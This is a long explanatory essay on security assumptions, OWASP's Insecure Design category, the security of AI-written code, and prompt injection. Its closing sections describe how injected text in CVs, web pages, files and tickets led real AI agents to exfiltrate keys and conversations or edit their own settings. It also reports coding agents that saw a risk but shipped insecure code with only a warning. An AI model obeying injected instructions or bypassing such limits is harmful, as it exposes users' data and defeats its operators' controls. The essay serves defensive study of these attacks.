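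The main example is an online bank. Its goal is that nobody except an account's owner, proxy or manager knows both the account number and the matching PIN. The anti-goal is that some other person eventually knows both. The analyst asks who would want this, which might be a thief or the bank's own quality assurance team. The analyst then asks why they would want it, to find larger anti-goals, such as stealing money from accounts. These larger anti-goals may have other branches. The analyst also asks how the anti-goal could be achieved, and breaks it into smaller steps until each is either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the software.

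To know both numbers, it is enough to know one and find the other. This gives two attacks:

1. Take a known account number and try PINs until one matches.
2. Take a known PIN and try account numbers until one matches.

Banks usually prevent the first attack, trying many PINs on one account, by allowing about three attempts per account. That limit does not prevent the second attack, trying one PIN on many accounts, which works for a thief who, as in the cinema's password reset, does not care whose account it is. If PINs have four digits and are evenly distributed, a thief who tries 1234 once on each of 100,000 accounts will open about ten of them and lock none. Van Lamsweerde's derivation leads to a second requirement, that nobody can try the same PIN on one account number after another.

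Researchers had already reported this attack on a real bank. Another of the four case studies also reproduced a known weakness, at an online CD shop where anybody could read a customer's order by guessing its number. These cases show that the method can lead to realistic attacks, but not that an analyst who had never heard of the attacks would have found them.

In the case study of an online shop with a separate payment company, the useful anti-goal came from negating an ordinary business goal. The result, "the item is sent but not paid", led the analysis to an attack by someone positioned between the parties. The same method might find the flaw in the cinema's group bookings, which STRIDE would probably have missed, because "customers hold seats that they never pay for" is a natural anti-goal for a box office.

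The method requires somebody to have stated the goal and the relevant facts about the world. It also has no natural end, because each countermeasure is a new goal that an attacker may want to defeat. Van Lamsweerde lists when the cycle stops as an open issue.

### Assumption-Driven Design

Analysts at the NSA spent decades reviewing other people's designs for unsupported assumptions. *Assumption-Driven Design* (Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw, 2018) turns that experience into a method for designers to use while a design can still change. Testers who used the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, by contrast, looked for unwarranted assumptions in existing systems.

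The designer keeps a list of assumptions. One entry might be that a program in one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others) cannot read another virtual machine's memory. That entry depends on a second, that the memory hardware works as intended. The designer also lists, for each requirement, the assumption that the design meets it.

A designer may not know whether an assumption is valid. Haley and colleagues recorded only whether the analyst believed an assumption. Loscocco and colleagues added a level of confidence, such as low, medium or high, and a threshold that the confidence has to reach. The designer can work next on any assumption below its threshold, and the design is complete when no such assumptions remain.

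After every change, the designer adds any new assumptions and reassesses all the old ones, including those already marked valid. The designer may make a change that breaks an old assumption, provided they mark that assumption as unsatisfied and return to it later.

To find assumptions that nobody has written down, the designer asks three questions about each component:

1. What must be true of this component for it to do its job?
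2. What must be true of it for the other components to depend on it safely?
3. What must be true of each component it depends on?

At Tymshare, the clear answer to the third question about the compiler would have been that the operating system must stop the compiler from writing to files that the user may not change. If that answer had been on a list, whoever gave the compiler its licence might have noticed the conflict.

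Loscocco and colleagues also advise imagining, before choosing a threat model, that an attacker has total control of each component in turn. This order keeps the choice of threat model from hiding assumptions. The threat model then determines which assumptions need attention, and two organisations can use the same list of assumptions with different thresholds.

Their term "trust relocation" describes how a security control moves a designer's assumptions about trust without eliminating them. Suppose each program on a computer protects its own data with encryption and its own access settings. The designer has to trust every program to do this properly. If the operating system enforces one central policy instead, the designer has to trust only the mechanism that enforces it. The designer aims to move trust to whatever deserves it most. Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that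 it be small enough to analyse completely, is one test of whether a central mechanism deserves so much trust.

### Adding wireless access to a wired network

Their worked example is an organisation with a closed, wired network that wants to connect its computers wirelessly without significantly increasing risk. The table paraphrases their list and adds their verdicts.

| Assumption about the wired network | After adding wireless access |
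|---|---|
| 1. Computers connect only by wire | Invalid, replaced by "by wire or wirelessly" |
| 2. The security risks of connecting are acceptable | Needs validating again, through 2a to 2h |
| 2a. Outsiders' computers cannot reach the servers | Invalid |
| 2b. Only the organisation's systems can communicate | To be rechecked |
| 2c. All traffic comes from the organisation's systems | To be rechecked |
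| 2d. Only the organisation's computers can see the traffic | Invalid |
| 2e. Computers connect only through the installed network device | To be rechecked |
| 2f–2h. Computers have enough protection from outside, network and server attacks | To be rechecked |

Before the change, an eavesdropper had to reach a cable, but now a receiver in the car park may be enough, and a transmitter there might be able to insert traffic. Because 2d no longer holds, the designer has a reason to encrypt the traffic. Encryption adds its own assumptions, which differ between Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other technologies. One is presumably that only the organisation's computers hold the keys, so a stolen laptop would threaten the network.

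Loscocco and colleagues name only assumptions 2a and 2d as invalid. By their reasoning, 2c also looks doubtful, because a transmitter that can insert traffic is not one of the organisation's systems. They offer the list only as an illustration, but it shows that careful people could disagree about which assumptions a change has broken.

They call the method's benefits significant but difficult to quantify, and report no measurements. They also cannot name the designs they reviewed, so outsiders cannot check how often the method found a flaw that other reviewers had missed.

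### What people write down: 640 assumptions

Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined the assumptions that people recorded in practice. They collected 96 threat models of a real online service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students made 91 and experts made five. The participants worked on paper for two and a half hours and listed their assumptions on a separate sheet. The students listed 602 assumptions and the experts listed 38.

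The researchers then classified what each assumption did in the threat model.

| Role of the assumption | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules a threat out | 58% | 74% |
| Explains why a threat applies | 24% | 18% |
| Affects a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Unclear | 2% | 5% |

About 70 per cent of the students' assumptions and 58 per cent of the experts' contained only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", with no stated purpose. The researchers had to infer the role of each from the rest of the model.

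This matters because the most common kind of assumption leads a team to stop considering a threat, which still applies if the assumption is false. One participant ruled out several threats by assuming that encryption keys were stored safely. If an auditor later found the keys in a shared folder, the team would have to reconsider those threats, but couldn't identify them from a note that said only that the keys were safe. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the assumed condition and its effect on particular threats.

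Only about 9 per cent of the assumptions referred to the attacker, and about half of those did so indirectly. For example, one participant wrote that employees had unguessable passwords, which implies that attackers cannot guess them. Beliefs about attackers go out of date especially easily because attackers acquire new tools and learn of new weaknesses. Nobody has a reason to revisit such a belief if it was never written down.

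Van Landuyt and Joosen compared the assumptions with a description of the service and did not inspect the service itself, so they could not know whether the assumptions were true, such as whether it stored its keys safely. They marked an assumption as implausible only in clear cases, and found 39 among the students' assumptions and one among the experts'. One student had assumed that delivery reports were useless to attackers, although they reveal who has received or read a document.

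They also could not count assumptions that nobody wrote down, which may be the more dangerous ones. The time limit may have encouraged participants to rule threats out, and the exercise excluded denial of service and elevation of privilege. All the models concerned one system, and 38 assumptions from five people are too few for a reliable comparison between experts and students. The number of assumptions in a model had no discernible relationship with the number of threats, so the study is not evidence that listing more assumptions makes an analysis more thorough. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024), a web page by Van Landuyt, provides both data sets for download, so other researchers can check the classifications.

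### Interviews with researchers and automatic tools

Research on how developers handle assumptions has been slow, partly because developers seldom record them. Van Landuyt and Joosen cite industry surveys in which many practitioners did not know the concept well and interpreted it differently. They describe SecureDrop, which lets sources send documents to journalists anonymously, as an exception because it publishes its security assumptions so that anybody can challenge them.

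In *What do you assume?*, Corallo, Weber and colleagues (2024) wanted to base a definition on real security assumptions but found few public ones, so they interviewed nine security researchers at a German university about the Dutch smart electricity grid and reviewed 53 publications. They define a security-related assumption as a statement that someone takes to be true, that can be violated, and that comes from a particular perspective. It becomes a requirement if the designers decide to make it true. At the cinema, "each customer makes a single booking" is an assumption until the website enforces it.

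Corallo and colleagues present the definition as a theory because they had limited data. They interviewed no one as a working developer, and planned to ask software engineers around the world whether they agreed with the definition.

Other researchers have tried to collect assumptions automatically. *Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub* (2023) explains that interviews and document reviews take so much work that studies usually find few examples. Its approach searches GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the paper leaves implicit assumptions for future work.

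Two tools from 2026 use language models to look for implicit assumptions. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) starts from a written requirement such as "the system shall respond quickly". It picks out the most ambiguous words and suggests assumptions that may lie behind them, along with clarifications. An analyst confirms or edits these suggestions before the software rewrites the requirement. In a human evaluation, the tool had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.78. The data set released with it, which contains 847 assumptions in 312 requirements, is synthetic.

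*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) studies the unstated assumptions language models make when they write programs. Asked for a login system, a model might protect the passwords with MD5, an obsolete method, without telling the developer that it has made a choice. The program still passes its functional tests. Wu's tool lists such choices beside the code, so the developer can reject one and have the model rewrite only the affected part. Wu's benchmark has 180 tasks with 676 known assumptions. On a strict test of whether the tool had identified the right decision, the best openly available model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.66 out of 1. Only 3 per cent of the tasks involved a security assumption, so this score is weak evidence of how well the tool finds them.

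Neither tool is well suited to finding the cinema's mistake. "A booking of more than fifteen seats requires a deposit" contains no vague word for HiddenLens to detect. A reader can find the use of MD5, a decision in S, in the code, but the belief that customers book only once belongs to W and may not appear in the code at all.

### Incomplete lists and the cost of upkeep

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can list every assumption. Loscocco and colleagues accept this, saying that people have to judge when a list is complete and may need to revisit that judgement, and that a design can be only as good as its designers' ability to spot assumptions. They mention experiments in which researchers used sound to make a device's motion sensor give false readings. Few designers would have thought to record the assumption that nobody would do this.

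They answer, reasonably, that an incomplete list still improves the odds. The credit card analysts needed only one entry to discover that merchants could read the card details. But a long list can also look thorough, and a reader cannot tell from it what is missing.

Keeping the records up to date is the more practical problem. A design with 60 assumptions that goes through 40 changes would require 2,400 reassessments if the designer followed the method literally. Loscocco and colleagues admit that full tracking is burdensome without automated tools, and that any large design will need them. Until such tools are available, they advise concentrating on the assumptions that matter most to security. They add that the records save work later, when a new team has to change the design or decide whether it suits a different environment. A tool could reduce the work by flagging only the assumptions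 that a change is likely to affect. About 65 per cent of the assumptions in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study named a part of the data-flow diagram, so a tool could start by matching those assumptions to the parts that changed.

Nobody in this line of work has compared similar systems designed with and without a list of assumptions, so the claim that a list is worth the effort rests on experience and worked examples. The case is strongest for systems that will last for years and change hands. A small team that rebuilds its product every few months may get most of the benefit from a single page that it rereads before each release.

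*Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) recommends recording what a protocol assumes about attackers, then replacing some of those assumptions with checks that run while the protocol is in use. Lowe's repair to the Needham–Schroeder protocol does this by adding the sender's name to the second message. The initiator, A, can check the name and no longer has to assume that everyone it talks to is honest.

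Where a check is impossible, somebody has to find out whether the assumption holds. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) warns that this can be difficult in a running system even when the designers have stated the assumption. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) proposes rewriting each assumption as a testable statement and challenging it with simulated attacks. Some tests take much less work. The cinema chain could have searched its own records to see whether customers ever book twice.

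## From 2021: insecure design becomes a listed category

OWASP's Top 10 list of web application risks reaches many more working programmers than research papers about recording assumptions do. In 2021, OWASP added a new category, Insecure Design, in fourth place. Security firm NVISO's article *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) calls the addition very surprising at the time, because nothing like it had been on the list before. Earlier editions consisted mainly of technical vulnerabilities and logic errors.

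OWASP separated this category of "missing or ineffective control design" from implementation defects because the two have different causes and remedies, as McGraw had argued in the earlier dispute. It added that insecure design does not cause every other risk on the list.

The entry also includes advice on handling assumptions. For each user story, a short description of a feature from the user's point of view, teams should work out what happens when the feature succeeds and when it fails. They should then analyse the assumptions behind both outcomes, check that these are still accurate, decide how to validate them, and write down the results. OWASP also recommends limiting how much of a resource each user can consume, which would apply to cinema seats.

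### From fourth place to sixth

In the 2025 edition Insecure Design fell to sixth. The table compares the figures that OWASP published for the category in the two editions.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the list | 4th | 6th |
| CWE entries in the category | 40 | 39 |
| Average incidence | 3.00% | 1.86% |
| Highest incidence | 24.19% | 22.18% |
| Average share of applications tested for an entry | 42.51% | 35.18% |
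| Total occurrences | 262,407 | 729,882 |

OWASP says the category fell because Security Misconfiguration and Software Supply Chain Failures overtook it, and because the industry has made "noticeable improvements" in threat modelling and now puts more emphasis on secure design.

Insecure Design could have fallen two places without any improvement in design, because two other categories overtook it. Cryptographic Failures and Injection also dropped two places, from second to fourth and from third to fifth, so the three kept their order. Supply chain failures, one of the two categories that overtook them, owe much of their position to OWASP's survey, in which practitioners overwhelmingly voted them a top concern. They have a limited presence in the test data.

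The average incidence is easy to misread. OWASP describes such averages as the share of applications with one or more of a category's weaknesses. But the figure seems to be an average over the individual weaknesses, since at least one of those in Insecure Design reached 22.18 per cent. Suppose each of the 39 weaknesses occurred in 1.86 per cent of applications, independently of the others. The share of applications with at least one would be

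1 − (1 − 0.0186)³⁹ ≈ 0.52

Weaknesses probably cluster in badly made applications, so the true share would be lower. Still, 1.86 per cent does not mean 98 applications in 100 are free of design flaws.

The two editions used different data and counted different weaknesses, so the drop from 3.00 to 1.86 per cent doesn't measure progress. The near tripling of occurrences doesn't show that security got worse, because automated tools list every instance of a weakness while human testers tend to list it once. OWASP ignores the number of occurrences when it ranks categories.

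A more basic problem is that the data come largely from automated tests. The contributors, who supplied results for over 2.8 million applications, include Semgrep, Sonar and Veracode, which all sell tools that scan code. Such a tool can detect that an application stores passwords as plain text, but not a flaw like the one in the cinema's group bookings. OWASP acknowledges that some important risks may never be reliably testable, so it selects only eight of the ten categories from the data and the other two from the survey.

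### Which weaknesses count as design

OWASP assigns entries from the CWE catalogue to each category so that it can rank the categories using test results. Between MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2021 Category A04:2021* and its *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025*, 11 entries left Insecure Design and 10 joined it. One that left was "Business Logic Errors", which describes the cinema's problem rather well.

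Several of the new entries look like coding errors. "Use of Potentially Dangerous Function" is close to McGraw's standard example of a bug, a call to `gets()`. Another is calling a function with incorrectly specified arguments, and a third is using Java's `System.exit()`, which can shut down a whole web application.

Race conditions, also added in 2025, are harder to classify. Suppose a customer spends the same cinema voucher in two browser windows at once. Both requests check that the voucher is unused before either marks it as used, so the customer gets two tickets. As with a missing permission check, this is a bug if the specification covered the case and a design flaw if nobody thought of it, and a scanner cannot distinguish between the two.

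OWASP counts many design flaws under other categories. Its first example of insecure design is account recovery by personal questions, but it files the CWE entry for weak password recovery under Authentication Failures. It also files missing authorisation under Broken Access Control. The 1.86 per cent therefore includes some bugs and leaves out some of the best-known design flaws.

In their lecture slides *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, Muhammad, Poll and Vranken sort the 39 entries by subject. Ten concern information leaks, such as passwords stored in plain text. The entries that sound most like design, including "Trust Boundary Violation" and "Violation of Secure Design Principles", are under "Misc."

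MITRE says it copied the mapping directly from OWASP and will work with OWASP to improve it, possibly by changing the CWE itself. It objects to how general some of the entries are. "Protection Mechanism Failure", for example, covers a whole theme. MITRE attached the same note to the 2021 mapping.

OWASP keeps its categories broad partly because some CWE entries apply only to certain programming languages, so a list of ten single entries would be partly irrelevant to many teams. The catalogue also has several entries for the same common vulnerability, and testers differ in which one they use. OWASP groups entries by root cause where it can, because that gives better guidance on fixing the vulnerabilities, and it limits each category to 40 entries. Five of the ten categories now contain more than 30.

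Muhammad and colleagues ask whether this trend from specific to generic makes the list less useful for raising awareness and deciding what to do. A broad heading works well enough in a training course, where its purpose is to get teams to think about design at all, but it is a poor measurement. I would not use either the ranking or the incidence figure to judge whether designs are getting better.

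### Controls that nobody asked an AI model to write

The 2025 list appeared as many people were starting to build software by describing it to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. Someone who asks for a booking site may not mention any security requirements. The agent then decides which controls to include, and often nobody reviews that decision. Scanners can find many of the flaws if models mainly reproduce old coding mistakes, but they will help much less if models mainly leave out controls that nobody requested, such as permission checks and limits on repeated requests.

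The academic benchmarks show that AI-written code is often insecure, but they are less informative about why. *BaxBench* (2025) tests whether models can write complete back ends, the server-side parts of web applications. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Each program is tested for correct behaviour and then attacked. Even the best of the first 11 models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

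Later models have done better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites published results in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct and secure programs for 56.1 per cent of tasks. When the prompt also named the weaknesses being tested, the figure rose to 68.6 per cent. The model could therefore prevent some of the attacks that had succeeded, but had not done so until the prompt named the weaknesses. Farinha calls this a specification failure, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the model cannot implement a protection even when asked.

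The SusVibes benchmark gives a less encouraging result. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built from 186 feature requests in real open-source projects, all of which human programmers had implemented with a vulnerability. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 57 per cent of the requests but secure ones for only 11.8 per cent, and hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. The tasks are harder than average because they were chosen from ones people had already failed at, and the model dates from the first half of 2025. The low figure is therefore a poor guide to what agents do on ordinary tasks in late 2026.

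Neither benchmark was built to compare missing controls with injection bugs, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), an audit of real applications, comes closer. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications that Claude Code or Lovable, a similar product, had almost entirely written. They randomly chose 200 of the web applications that were running on the public internet. AI auditors listed suspected vulnerabilities, an automated test filtered them, and two of the researchers checked every one that remained. They confirmed 1,186, and 91 per cent of the 200 applications had at least one.

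| OWASP category | Vulnerabilities | Share of total | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken Access Control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication Failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Insecure Design | 62 | 5.2% | 25.0% |

Missing or faulty checks on who users are and what they may do were about two and a half times as common as injection, though injection still affected more than half the applications. The audit had no comparison group of applications written by people, so it can't show that AI models are worse than programmers at avoiding these flaws.

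The researchers also traced how each vulnerability arose. In 658 cases, or 55.5 per cent, the code broke what they call a hidden security rule, one that is necessary for safety but that the user never stated. They filed only 62 cases under Insecure Design, which again suggests that OWASP's category captures a small part of the problem. But not all of the 658 are missing controls in the usual sense. One example is a page that displays text from outside without first making it harmless, a classic injection bug that a skilled programmer would avoid without being told.

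Other cases resemble failures from the 1970s. In one application, the agent added a permission check to a new set of functions but left 11 older ones unprotected, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. Deng and colleagues attribute 110 vulnerabilities to security changes applied to only part of the code, and another 50 to temporary code that nobody finished. One login page let in anybody who typed a registered email address, because the agent had left only a note to add password checking later.

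*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) found that, in login systems, models were more consistent at handling database commands safely than at designing session timeouts or protecting users from CSRF, an attack in which another website submits requests in a logged-in user's name. Safe database commands need a standard pattern in one place, while a session timeout involves the whole application. Models asked for a "secure and clean" system did not reliably include limits on login attempts.

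Limits of this kind seem to be especially rare. Farinha searched the 28 programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the *BaxBench* scenarios in one framework. None limited the rate of requests or the use of resources, and none locked an account after repeated failed logins. Naming the tested weaknesses in the prompt did not change this, because *BaxBench* does not test for these controls. When the model received a list of general security requirements, 16 of the 28 programs limited requests or resources and 5 locked accounts.

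This was a vendor's test, since Farinha works for a security company and designed the open-source tool that supplied the requirements. The counts also come from a text search, which can detect a control but not confirm that it works. The zeros are still striking, because an attacker who books 600 cinema seats in small batches relies on this omission.

Together, the studies suggest that models leave out unrequested controls more often than they write injection bugs, at least in web applications built from scratch. The evidence is good for permission and login checks, thinner for rate limits, and almost absent for workflow checks, such as checking that a customer has paid before the site issues a ticket.

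### Putting the requirements in the prompt

If the models' main problem is unstated requirements, stating them should help. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested this by writing 100 specifications for web applications and having two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each build every one twice. The two prompts were identical except that one ended with a paragraph of security requirements, including safe database commands, strong password storage, access control and protection from CSRF. Scanners then examined all 400 applications.

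With the extra paragraph, the scanners reported 35 per cent fewer problems, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 29 to 40 per cent. Both agents improved by similar amounts. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

However, the agents met the requirements partly by installing more dependencies, which are packages of code written by other people. The average application's list of dependencies roughly doubled, from about 3 packages to more than 6. Serious warnings about known vulnerabilities in dependencies rose from 198 to 344. In the Node.js applications, which account for those warnings, the number of warnings per package did not rise, so the increase came from the agents choosing more packages rather than worse ones.

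Some of the additions were pointless. Twenty of the Node.js specifications described applications with no user accounts. With the security paragraph, 36 of 38 comparable applications built from these specifications still included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of 38 without the paragraph. The agents apparently took "hash passwords" to mean that the application needed passwords. Each new package also adds to W the assumption that its maintainers are honest and competent, and the person who wrote the prompt may not know the package is there.

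Andročec suggests naming the packages as well as the protections. Among applications that needed certain login and database functions, the 12 that used only simpler packages had no serious warnings, while the other 67 had about five each. The advice needs a proper test, because Andročec noticed this pattern only after collecting the data and 12 applications is a small sample.

The scanners' results have the same limitation as OWASP's data. Most of the improvement was in things a scanner can easily detect, such as missing security headers (short instructions a website sends to the browser). The paragraph contained no requirement to limit repeated requests.

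Requirements can also conflict with what a tester expects. In Farinha's main *BaxBench* run, 86 per cent of the correctly working programs resisted every attack when the model had the list of requirements, compared with 65 per cent without it. But fewer programs worked correctly with the list, 21 instead of 26, so the number that were both correct and secure barely changed, at 18 with the list and 17 without. In several cases the new code was stricter than the tests allowed. One program refused passwords shorter than eight characters, so it rejected the test's password, "pass1".

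A list of requirements also doesn't help with weaknesses it omits, and the same is true of a STRIDE chart or a list of assumptions. In one scenario, an attacker could tie up the server with a specially constructed search pattern. None of the 41 requirements the tool returned covered this, and the program failed the test. When the prompt named the weakness, the model prevented it.

Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each task three times under each of eight conditions. With a short, non-expert request, the vulnerability came back in 25.7 per cent of runs. Adding that the code should be "ready for production" cut this to 11.0 per cent, and giving the agent a set of security instructions cut it to 11.9 per cent. With a more capable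 model, the rate was almost unchanged at 26.2 per cent.

A detailed technical prompt made matters worse, raising the figure to 45.7 per cent. Judging by their records, the agents seem to have followed the detailed instructions more literally and relied less on their own judgement about security. In Jackson's terms, the user had supplied more of the specification S, and the agent treated it as complete.

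In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent identified the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. Relying on a warning assumes that the user will understand it and act on it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an observational study, gives some reason to doubt that. In the 14 coding sessions it describes, only two participants caught security problems that nobody had mentioned. One saw that the AI-written code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns.

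### From advice to law

Users who cannot judge a software design have to rely on its maker, and governments have begun to say so. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published guidance called Secure by Design. They asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to find and change unsafe settings. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge to work towards seven goals within a year. The goals included wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords, and a measurable reduction in whole classes of vulnerability.

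The pledge carries no penalty for a company that signs it and does nothing. The campaign also lost its two leading officials, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who left CISA in April 2025. Some practitioners think the campaign had an effect. *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025) quotes Chris Hughes, the head of a security company, who took Insecure Design's fall in the ranking as a sign that "perhaps not all efforts are virtue-signaling pledges". The fall is weak evidence of an effect, since Injection and Cryptographic Failures also fell two places.

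The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes secure design a legal duty. It applies to products with digital elements, which include most connected devices and software supplied commercially in the EU. Manufacturers must design, develop and produce them with security appropriate to the risks. The requirements include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, as little exposure to attack as possible, and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale.

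To decide what is appropriate, the manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, document it and keep it up to date. The assessment must consider the product's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable use and conditions of use. This comes close to requiring manufacturers to write down a threat model and at least some of the assumptions in W. The requirement makes no exception for code written by an AI agent.

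The Act came into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The design requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

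Manufacturers may check their own compliance for most products. A team that has not thought of an attack can therefore omit it from both the design and the risk assessment, although a regulator could later object on the basis of "reasonably foreseeable use". The cinema chain's website would probably fall outside the Act, which does not cover standalone websites. Its phone app could be covered, along with the booking server the app needs to work.

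## From 2022: language models that do not separate instructions from data

A manufacturer can meet every requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act and still build its product around a component with a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, have such a weakness because they process their developer's instructions together with other people's text and may act on either. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The name dates from 2022 and comes from SQL injection, a similar attack on database commands.

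The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC article by David C, describes a recruitment system that tells a model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, then adds the text of each CV. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

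In Jackson's scheme, the requirement R is that the employer's criteria determine who gets an interview. The specification S is that the program sends the model the employer's instruction followed by the CV. S meets R only under the assumption W that the model will treat the CV purely as material to assess. Because W is false, the attack works even if programmers implement S perfectly. Security researchers therefore widely treat prompt injection as a design flaw.

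### How a prepared statement protects a database

Suppose the cinema's website looks up bookings by surname. An unsafe program builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT seat FROM bookings WHERE surname = '" + name + "'"
```

This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien. The apostrophe closes the quotation early, so the database parses "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker can choose text after the apostrophe that the database will run.

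A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, has a placeholder where the name should go:

```
SELECT seat FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?
```

1. The program sends this template to the database.
2. The database works out what the command will do, before it has seen any name.
3. The program sends the name separately, and the database compares it with the surnames on file.

By the time the name arrives, the database has finished reading instructions. It treats whatever the customer typed as a surname, however odd.

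### One stream of tokens

A language model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around a document to label it as data, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and their effect depends on the model's training. The model can still follow instructions inside the marked document. In a database query with placeholders, by contrast, the command is fixed before the data arrive, so the database cannot treat the data as part of the command.

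In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular agents of the same type as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer with access to files and accounts. All four, including one whose developers had made security a main goal, fed trusted and untrusted text into the same input. The safety rules in such agents are usually text in that input too, so later text can override them.

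David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare's compiler was also a confused deputy, but engineers could repair it by using a separate capability for each file, which showed whose authority each request relied on. A language model mixes everything it reads, so nobody can reliably tell which passage led to a particular action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, notes that software for tracking the origin of data currently has to assume that a model's output depends on all its inputs.

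David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one prepared statements provide for SQL injection. Designers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and limit those tools with safeguards that do not rely on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may be unsuitable for a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare on websites only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

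This argument applies to the current kind of model, and somebody may invent another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as open questions whether a practical model could provably separate instructions from data, and how to define that separation precisely. A model that separated them would still be vulnerable to false data. An agent that ignores every instruction in an invoice can still pay the wrong account if an attacker has changed the account number.

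### Eleven attacks on real products

The same paper analyses eleven attacks on commercial and open-source AI products. One involved ChatGPT's Mac app, which had a feature called Memories that stored information about the user for later conversations. The design relied on the assumption that these memories came from the user. But an attacker could make the app store a memory of their choosing by putting instructions in a document or web page. From then on, the app sent everything the user discussed to the attacker's server, by requesting an invisible image whose address contained the user's text.

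The app had no control to stop outside text from writing to its memory, and no control to stop it from contacting any server at any time, even if the user's request did not require it. Because the memory persisted, a single malicious web page could expose every later conversation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but some listed commands could run without approval. One was ping, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Allowing it was safe only if ping sent out nothing of value. But ping first looks up the other computer's name, and that request can reach a server run by an attacker. Instructions in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out as part of the lookup. The missing control was a restriction on how the agent could use a permitted command.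 A data-flow diagram would have revealed the problem only if it had shown the lookup as a flow.

The table summarises the other nine attacks, with the defences that the paper proposes.

| Product | What the attack achieved | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made it collect private data and hide them in a link | Checks on links, and approval before it reads sensitive data |
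| Devin, a programming agent | A web page made it publish its files on the internet | Limits that the agent cannot change on what it may expose |
| Devin again | A web page made it send out secret keys | No contact with unknown servers, and no access to secrets by default |
| Amp, a programming agent | It changed its own settings so that an attacker's commands could run | Settings that the agent cannot edit |
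| DeepSeek's chatbot | An uploaded file ran a script that took over the user's account | Strict separation of uploaded files from web code |
| Command-line tools that use a model | The model's output contained codes that controlled the user's terminal | Removal of dangerous codes from output |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | It copied personal details from one website to another | Isolation, or control of where data may flow |
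| Cursor, a code editor | A support ticket made it leak keys from the user's computer | Access only to the current project |
| An agent that operates a computer | A web page persuaded it to paste a command into a terminal | A barrier between web content and system tools |

All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, the principle that sensitive data should not reach untrusted places. By the paper's count, six also broke least privilege and three broke complete mediation. These labels involve some judgement. For example, the discussion of the ChatGPT attack includes least privilege, but the summary table does not.

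The eleven are not a representative sample either. Ten come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the longer companion report, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). The eleven show that several companies made similar false assumptions, but they cannot be used to estimate how common such flaws are or how often criminals exploit them.

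### Enforcing a policy outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should keep the model out of the trusted computing base, much as an operating system does with an ordinary program. The model proposes actions, and a reference monitor outside it checks each one against a policy. A successful injection then does no harm unless the policy permits the resulting action.

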